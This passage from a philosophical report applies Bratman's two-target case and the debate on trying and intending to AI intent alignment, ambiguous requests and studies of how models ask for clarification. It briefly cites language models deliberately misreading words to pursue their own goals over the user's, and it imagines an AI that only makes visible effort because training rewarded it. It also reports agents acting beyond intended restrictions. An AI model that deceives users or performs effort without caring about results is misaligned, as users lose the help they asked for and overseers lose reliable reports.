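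Unlike Ben, the player has no scruples to overcome. She is trying hard to steer her missile into target 1, whereas he merely accepts the deaths. If both have the same kind of intention, that intention explains little of the difference between them. Something else, such as a guiding desire or an intention to try to hit target 1, must explain why she steers towards it, and Bratman already appeals to these. He could accept that she prefers hitting target 1 to missing both targets, and is committed to that ranking, without agreeing that she intends to hit it.

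### What the word "intentional" is for

Kelley (2026), in *The Normative Function of Intentional Action*, asks why people need a concept of intentional action. She imagines someone sitting outside a coffee shop who sees a couple walking, a dog barking, a leaf falling and a person tripping. People can judge nearly any event good or bad, and they can praise or blame one another for much of what they do. But nobody has the time or attention to assess everything, so people need a quick way to pick out what deserves assessment.

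Kelley argues that we use the concept of intentional action as a convenient, though imperfect, guide to which actions deserve our attention. We can usually tell at a glance whether someone is doing something intentionally, without knowing what led up to it or what will follow. Intentional actions are also worth assessing, because people can change them in response to criticism and because they reveal what a person is like.

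This could explain the Knobe effect, in which people are more likely to call an effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good, even if the person seems to have the same control over it. Kelley points out that control comes in degrees, and when someone has a middling degree of it, our judgement can depend on other information. In everyday life we often do not know whether an action will turn out to be important, but we know from the chairman story that the environment will suffer. We can already see that his action deserves assessment, so we are more likely to call it intentional.

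The explanation applies only when the agent exercised the relevant kind of control. A man who forgets his partner's birthday may deserve criticism, but we do not say that he forgot it intentionally, because he lacked that control. Kelley also notes that the Knobe effect is reversed in some cultures, where people call good effects intentional more readily than bad ones. She suggests that people in these cultures may sometimes give praise priority over blame.

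Bratman suggested in 1984 that a concern with responsibility shapes what we call intentional but not what we say a person intends. Kelley's account supports the first claim, with a qualification. She thinks people usually decide whether an action is intentional by looking for control, without first asking whether anyone is responsible. The need to direct evaluation helps determine how much control is enough, and it affects particular judgements mainly in borderline cases. She presents her explanations as sketches that need more empirical support.

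Her argument does not establish the second part, because she assumes that the chairman does not intend to harm the environment. She does call his attitude "intention-like", because he has settled on a course that he knows will cause the harm. The same need to direct evaluation might also affect our use of "intend". Knobe's 2004 finding suggests that it affects that word less, since most people who call the harm intentional do not say that the chairman intended it.

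Bratman also has a theoretical reason for not letting responsibility determine what we say people intend. We use intentions to explain and predict what people will do, including which means they will look for and which plans they will give up. If we said that the runner intended to wear down his sneakers just because he was responsible for the damage, we would expect him to act in ways that he does not. Bratman's notion of motivational potential allows the runner to wear down his sneakers intentionally without intending to.

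A defender of the Simple View could instead use Kelley's account to question our verdicts about the chairman, Ben and the runner. If the badness of an effect can make us call it intentional when the person has only moderate control over it, those verdicts may be unreliable. The defender could then say that the Simple View is about clear cases of intentional action, in which evaluation does not affect the verdict. This reply would not help with the two-target case, because hitting target 1 harms nobody and the player controls her missile with skill until it arrives.

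## An AI that serves several readings of one request

Whether trying requires intending also matters in AI safety research, because one definition of an aligned AI depends on trying. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with the person it works for if it is trying to do what that person wants. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific name "intent alignment". The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. A human assistant who tries his hardest but misunderstands an instruction is still aligned with his employer in this sense, and so is an AI that makes the same mistake.

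Misunderstandings are common because many requests have more than one reading. An AI that cannot tell which reading the person meant may hedge by acting to serve more than one. It is then rather like the player who shoots at two targets. Neither Christiano nor Bratman makes this comparison, which is this report's own analysis.

The comparison assumes that an AI can both try to do things and intend to do them, which is open to dispute. Christiano finds it unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI. He thinks it would be a mistake to say that an AI is trying to achieve whatever its training optimized it for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but people are not motivated to maximize it.

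### Doing what the user wants

Christiano explains his definition with an AI that goes to buy apples because it thinks its user likes them, when she prefers oranges. He counts this AI as aligned because it is trying to do what she wants, even though buying apples is not what she wants. He means the definition *de dicto*, so doing what she wants has to be the AI's own goal. On a *de re* reading, it would be enough for the AI to be trying to do some particular thing that she in fact wants.

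The two readings can also differ in the opposite way, when an AI tries to do a thing that someone wants without trying to do what she wants. Suppose an AI's only goal is to buy oranges, and the person it works for happens to want oranges. It may behave just like an aligned AI until she says that she would rather have pears. An AI that was trying to do what she wants would then look for pears, but this one would keep buying oranges.

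An AI with its own goals has more room to pursue them when a request is ambiguous. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) cites work by Jio Choi and co-authors in which language models deliberately misread words such as quantifiers to advance their own goals over the user's. Such a model may do something the user's words allow, but it is not trying to do what she wants.

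### Four ways to respond

One of Saparina and Lapata's examples is a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Suppose Nora makes this request and the AI cannot tell which reading she means.

The AI can act on its best guess and list only films that cost $20 million, whatever their genre. This resembles shooting at the target with its label on the back, which the shooter hits without knowing whether it is target 1 or target 2. The AI knows which list it is giving, but not whether Nora meant that one. If the guess is right, the AI has intentionally given her that list, but it is less clear whether it has intentionally given her *what she wanted*. That may depend on how much it succeeded through good judgement rather than luck. The comparison is imperfect because the shooter earns a reward for hitting either target,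 while Nora wants only one of the lists.

The AI might instead give a vague answer, naming some horror films and thrillers and remarking that several of them cost about $20 million. This is like aiming one gun at two targets that are too close together to single out. The answer serves both readings equally, so even if Nora finds what she needs in it, the AI has not intentionally answered her reading in particular. Some requests do not allow this compromise. Saparina and Lapata point out that there may be no natural way to combine two database queries into one response.

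The AI can also give Nora two lists and explain which reading each one serves. This matches the stage of Bratman's example when the player's two machines are not yet connected. The AI can deliver both lists, so it can intend to deliver both without inconsistency. It delivers each list intentionally and intends to deliver each, as the Simple View requires.

The two-target case returns only when the AI's attempts cannot all succeed. Suppose Nora asks for a seat on "the late train" to York. Two trains fit, at eight and at ten, and both are full. When a passenger cancels, the seat goes to whoever claims it fastest, and the railway allows each person only one seat. The AI watches both trains and tries equally hard to get a seat on each, knowing that it can get at most one. If it is fast enough to get Nora a seat at eight, then by Bratman's criteria it got that seat intentionally. On the Simple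 View it therefore intended to get a seat at eight, and by the same reasoning it intended to get one at ten, although it knew that it could not get both. A defender of the Simple View who accepts Núñez's end-intention consistency can reply that the AI may intend both, as long as it does not expect either claim to succeed.

Nora is perhaps more likely to mean one train than the other, which makes the case less symmetrical than Bratman's. A defender of the Simple View might say that the AI intends to get a seat on the likelier train and treats the other seat as a backup. But if the AI then gets the backup seat through its speed, it gets that seat intentionally, even though on this account it did not intend to.

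### Not knowing which target counts

The player knows that hitting either target will win, but she may miss. An AI with an ambiguous request can usually produce either list of films easily, but it doesn't know which one the user wants. It is more like Ginet's person at the double doors, who pushes one and pulls the other because he doesn't know which way they open.

Because of this difference, most hedging poses no problem for the Simple View. Bratman's argument applies only when an agent has two goals that it believes it cannot achieve together, and uncertainty about what Nora meant does not make two lists incompatible.

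Someone could try to rebuild the argument by describing the AI's goals differently, but the result is weaker than the original. Nora meant only one thing, so the AI cannot both satisfy her *with the first list* and satisfy her *with the second*. If it intentionally satisfies her with the first list, the Simple View implies that it intended to satisfy her with that list, and presumably with the other one too. But while the player's skill takes her missile to target 1, nothing the AI does makes the first list the one Nora meant, so it is doubtful that the AI intentionally satisfies her with that list. It is more natural to say that it intentionally satisfies her by giving her both.

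### Guessing, hedging and asking

An AI can also ask Nora what she meant, which the player cannot do with her machines. Some invented figures show when this is worthwhile. Suppose the AI thinks one reading has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. We can score an answer from 0 to 1 for its quality if it addresses the reading Nora meant, and give it 0 if it does not. The AI can produce one answer of quality 0.9, or divide its effort and produce two of quality 0.8. The expected scores are:

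- one answer, to the likelier reading: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54;
- two answers: (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.8, less the cost of Nora's time in reading both;
- asking first, then one answer: 0.9, less the cost of the delay.

Giving Nora two answers is better than guessing unless the loss from the extra reading is more than 0.26. Asking her is better than guessing if the loss from the delay is less than 0.36. Asking is better than giving two answers only if the loss from the delay is at most 0.1 greater than the loss from the extra reading. If Nora is at her desk and the answers are long, the AI should probably ask. If she is asleep and the answers are short, it should give her both.

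Even if its every answer had quality 1, the AI would have reason to answer both readings. A guess at one reading would score only 0.6, while two answers would score 1 minus a deduction for Nora's time. In the linked video games, by contrast, a player with a better than even chance of success at a single machine did best to play only one.

The train case involves both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the AI has the same chance *s* of getting a seat on each train, and that if both claims would succeed, the railway grants one at random. If the AI claims only the likelier train, its chance of getting the seat Nora meant is 0.6*s*. If it claims both, its chance is *s*(1 − *s*) + *s*²/2, or *s* − *s*²/2. Claiming both is better when *s* is below 0.8. At *s* = 0.3, it raises the chance from 0.18 to 0.255. At *s* = 0.9, it lowers the chance from 0.54 to 0.495, because a seat on the wrong train too often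 blocks the right one.

Christiano gives no figures, but he says that an aligned AI should decide whether to ask by considering how important the choice is to the user, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. All three apply to the example. If the likelier reading had a probability of 0.95, a guess would score 0.855, and asking would be better only if the penalty for the delay were less than 0.045. If the task mattered ten times as much and the penalty stayed the same, asking would be better far more often. He adds that an AI may misjudge when it is acceptable to interrupt, which would be a mistake but not a failure of alignment.

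Sometimes the user's reply to a clarifying question could not improve the answer. One prompt in the experiments on factual questions in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tells a model to answer without asking if it could not reliably give a different answer under another reading. If the AI knows the budgets of thrillers but not of horror films, it can list all the horror films together with the $20 million thrillers. Even if Nora said she meant the budget to cover both genres, the AI could not pick out the $20 million horror films.

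### When serving both readings does harm

Nora loses a little time when the AI gives her two lists of films, but other hedges do real harm. Suppose she writes "cancel my booking for Thursday" when she has booked both a restaurant and a hotel for that day. If the AI cancels both, it will cancel the one she meant, but also one she wanted to keep.

Suppose cancelling the right booking is worth 1 to her and losing the other is worth −2. With the same probabilities as before, guessing scores (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 2), or −0.2. Cancelling both scores −1, and doing nothing scores 0. Asking scores 1 minus whatever she loses from the delay, so the AI should ask unless it cannot reach her in time to cancel.

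Strong consistency does not rule out this hedge, because the AI can easily carry out both cancellations. By contrast, the AI cannot get both train seats, but Nora may still want it to try for both. So an AI cannot decide whether to pursue two goals just by checking whether they are compatible.

In making the two cancellations, the AI also resembles Bratman's runner, who foresees that the marathon will wear down his sneakers. The AI foresees that it will cancel a booking Nora wants to keep, but it doesn't aim at that result. If Bratman is right about the runner, the AI deprives her of that booking intentionally even though it does not intend to. Nora also wanted to keep the other booking, so it would be a poor defence to say that the AI was only trying to do what she wanted.

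### Trying without commitment

If Holguín and Lederman are right that an agent can try to do something without intending to do it, an AI could meet Christiano's definition without intending to do what its user wants. It might then lack the commitment that normally comes with an intention. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts a definition of intention as "choice with commitment" from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. An agent with this commitment looks for means and rejects conflicting options, as in Bratman's theory, and also keeps track of whether its attempts succeed.

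Suppose the railway's website rejects Nora's bank card. An AI that intended only to try to buy her a ticket would have done what it intended and could stop. One that intended to get her the ticket would look for another way to pay, or tell her about the problem while there was still time. It would also turn down a delivery that required her to be at home on Friday evening, because that would keep her from taking the train. An AI that intended only to try might accept the delivery and keep trying to buy the ticket.

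One answer is that this commitment comes from a wider intention. The AI intends to satisfy Nora, and it tries for each train as a means to that. When one attempt fails, the wider intention is still unfulfilled, so the AI has a reason to try something else. Similarly, the most plausible description of the player is that she intends to hit one of the targets and tries for each as a means to that.

It is also better for the AI to commit to satisfying Nora than to serving one particular reading of her request. Intentions resist reconsideration, so an AI committed to getting a seat on the eight o'clock train might keep trying after Nora mentioned a dinner that ends at nine. An AI committed to satisfying her would drop the earlier train at once.

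The answer works if the AI has the wider intention, but Christiano's definition, as worded, doesn't require it. An AI might try its hardest to help only because its training rewarded visible effort. It could then be like the chess player who tries to beat a fragile friend because she would notice if he held back, and who doesn't care whether he wins. Such an AI would meet the definition, because it would be trying to do what the user wants, but it wouldn't care whether it succeeded.

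Christiano would probably not count this AI as aligned. He describes alignment as a matter of the assistant's motives, and he calls his definition "extremely imprecise". We could make it more precise by requiring that the AI's reasons for trying to do what the user wants are also reasons for doing it. This is the main condition in Holguín and Lederman's account of paradigmatic trying. The requirement is unnecessary if McCann and Adams are right that trying always involves intending. But then an AI that tries for both train seats intends to get each of them, which again raises Bratman's question about its rationality.

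### The two-target case under formal definitions

Computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention that are meant to be exact enough for machines. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition as an open problem and recalls that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their book on multiagent systems, called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". Bratman's two-target game is a good test of these definitions because they give different results for it. The results are calculated from the definitions, since their inventors do not discuss the game.

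Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention requires, roughly, that an agent have a plan it believes will bring about the outcome (as summarised by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*). The player thinks each of her shots will probably miss, so on this definition she intends neither hit.

Under a definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, by contrast, the player intends to hit both targets. An agent intends an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes that its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The player meets these conditions for each target. The definition does not require her to plan, the activity that Bratman's demand for consistency is meant to serve. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies Duff's definition to AI systems that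 learn from rewards.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To test this, they hold the outcome fixed at whatever it would have been if the agent had acted, and ask whether some alternative action becomes at least as good. Fixing one outcome may not be enough when an agent has several reasons to act. They imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. Either death alone would be reason enough, so he would still plant the bomb if one of them were going to die anyway. They therefore look for a minimal set of outcomes that, when fixed together, removes his reason to act.

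In the numerical version of the linked games, the player has a 0.1875 chance of hitting only target 1, the same chance of hitting only target 2, and so a 0.375 chance of the reward. Let the reward be worth 1 and the alternative be not to play. The test then gives:

- with nothing fixed, not playing is worth 0;
- with only the result for target 1 fixed, it is worth 0.1875;
- with only the result for target 2 fixed, it is also worth 0.1875;
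- with both results fixed, it is worth 0.375, as much as playing.

The smallest set contains both outcomes, so the player intends to affect each of them. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends to bring about a particular result if it intends to affect that outcome, the result is possible, and no other possible result would be better. For each target, a hit is possible and better than a miss. She therefore intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2, as McCann maintains. She does not intend to hit both, because that is impossible.

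The definition has a stranger consequence if we treat the results for the two targets as a single outcome. "A hit on target 1 and a miss on target 2" and "a miss on target 1 and a hit on target 2" are both possible, and no possible combination is better than either. So the player intends each of them. The two combinations contradict each other whatever she believes about the machines, so her intentions violate even weak consistency.

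Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest a way to avoid some of these results. They say their definition fits ordinary uses of "intends" best when an action's effects are certain or nearly so. When the effects are uncertain, they say, "hopes" is often the better word, as when someone buys a lottery ticket or a surgeon operates with a 30 per cent chance of a cure. Bratman can agree that the player hopes to hit target 1 and hopes to hit target 2.

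Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revise this definition because they object that it lets an agent intend things it cannot influence. In their example, a recommendation algorithm earns a reward whenever a user keeps watching, and users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. If that is the best outcome for the algorithm, the definition implies that the algorithm intends users to keep watching in their sleep, even though it cannot make them fall asleep.

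Their own definition concerns outcomes in particular *settings*, where a setting specifies everything the model leaves to chance. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if guaranteeing that outcome in that setting is part of a smallest set of guarantees that would make some other policy just as good. In the two-target case, we would need to guarantee a hit on target 1 in the settings where only the shot at target 1 succeeds, and a hit on target 2 in the settings where only the shot at target 2 succeeds. The player therefore intentionally causes whichever hit occurs, but never both in the same setting.

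This result preserves Bratman's judgement that the player hits target 1 intentionally and avoids any conflict between her aims, but it does not rescue the Simple View. Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from both intentional action and intentions for the future. Under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what actually happens. If both shots miss, the player has not intentionally caused a hit, and the definition does not separately cover an intention that fails, like Nora's on the morning of the flat battery. Bratman's argument depends on such intentions because it also concerns the target the player misses.

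For the request about films, hedging creates no conflict under either definition. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the AI intends to give Nora both lists. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the settings include what Nora meant, so if she wanted the first list, the AI gives her that one intentionally and the other is only a by-product.

Ward and colleagues also offer a test that does not require access to an agent's beliefs. An observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. They asked the language model GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and it advised the person to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. They infer that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the person. The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated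 French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

One could use the same method on an AI that hedges. If it learns that Nora already has one of the lists and then supplies only the other, it was giving her the first for the information in it. But the test would not show how the AI behaves after a failure. Ward and colleagues limit their formal framework to a single decision, whereas observing commitment takes several.

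### How language models handle ambiguous requests

Language models often act on one reading of a request without mentioning any other. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, but they also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions, the models nearly always answered directly. Even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful and does little to encourage models to reveal uncertainty.

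Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to hedge openly by listing up to five readings of a question with an answer to each. They rewarded it for covering more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions and penalised it for adding unnecessary answers to clear ones. On ambiguous database requests like the one about films, the trained model found every valid answer 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for the same model without the training and 18.3 per cent for a much larger one. Three people checked samples of the output and judged that about 90 per cent of the stated readings matched the answers given with them.

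The trained model also added readings that nobody had meant, even when a question was clear. This is largely why only about 41 per cent of the answers it gave to clear questions about a passage of text were correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses it is better to offer too many plausible readings than to commit silently to a wrong one. Their argument is convincing when the AI only offers answers, since the user can ignore the extra ones. It would be bad advice for an AI that acted on every reading, as the cancelled bookings show.

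Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, ask more often but not always in time. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the models that asked did so 43 to 50 per cent of the way through.

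By then it may be too late to ask about the goal. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points in the task. When the goal was unclear, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 without clarification. It was 0.78 if the clarification came a tenth of the way through and 0.50 if it came three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, the clarification made no difference. For example, an agent that has worked for thirty steps on a report for calendar quarters gains little from learning that the user meant fiscal quarters.

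Newer models still ask for clarification fairly rarely. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families on 48 tasks in which they had removed information or made it ambiguous. They ran each model in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools. When instructions were unclear, agents asked in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6 per cent in the fourth, so how often an agent asks depends heavily on the harness.

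The agents succeeded in 76.5 per cent of runs with full instructions and in 25 per cent when the goal was ambiguous. The second figure understates the value of asking, because nobody replied to the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that replies would have raised it to 31.6 per cent.

When the restrictions were ambiguous, the agents still completed 72.3 per cent of the tasks, but they kept within the intended restrictions in only 46.6 per cent of runs. That fell to 4.7 per cent when Huang and colleagues left the restrictions out, though agents are hardly at fault for breaking unstated rules. Huang and colleagues found that agents seldom ask when restrictions are unclear, and they advise users to say first what an agent may do and which data it may use. Asking matters most in such cases, because a user can ignore an unwanted list of films but may be unable to get back a hotel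 room that an agent has cancelled.
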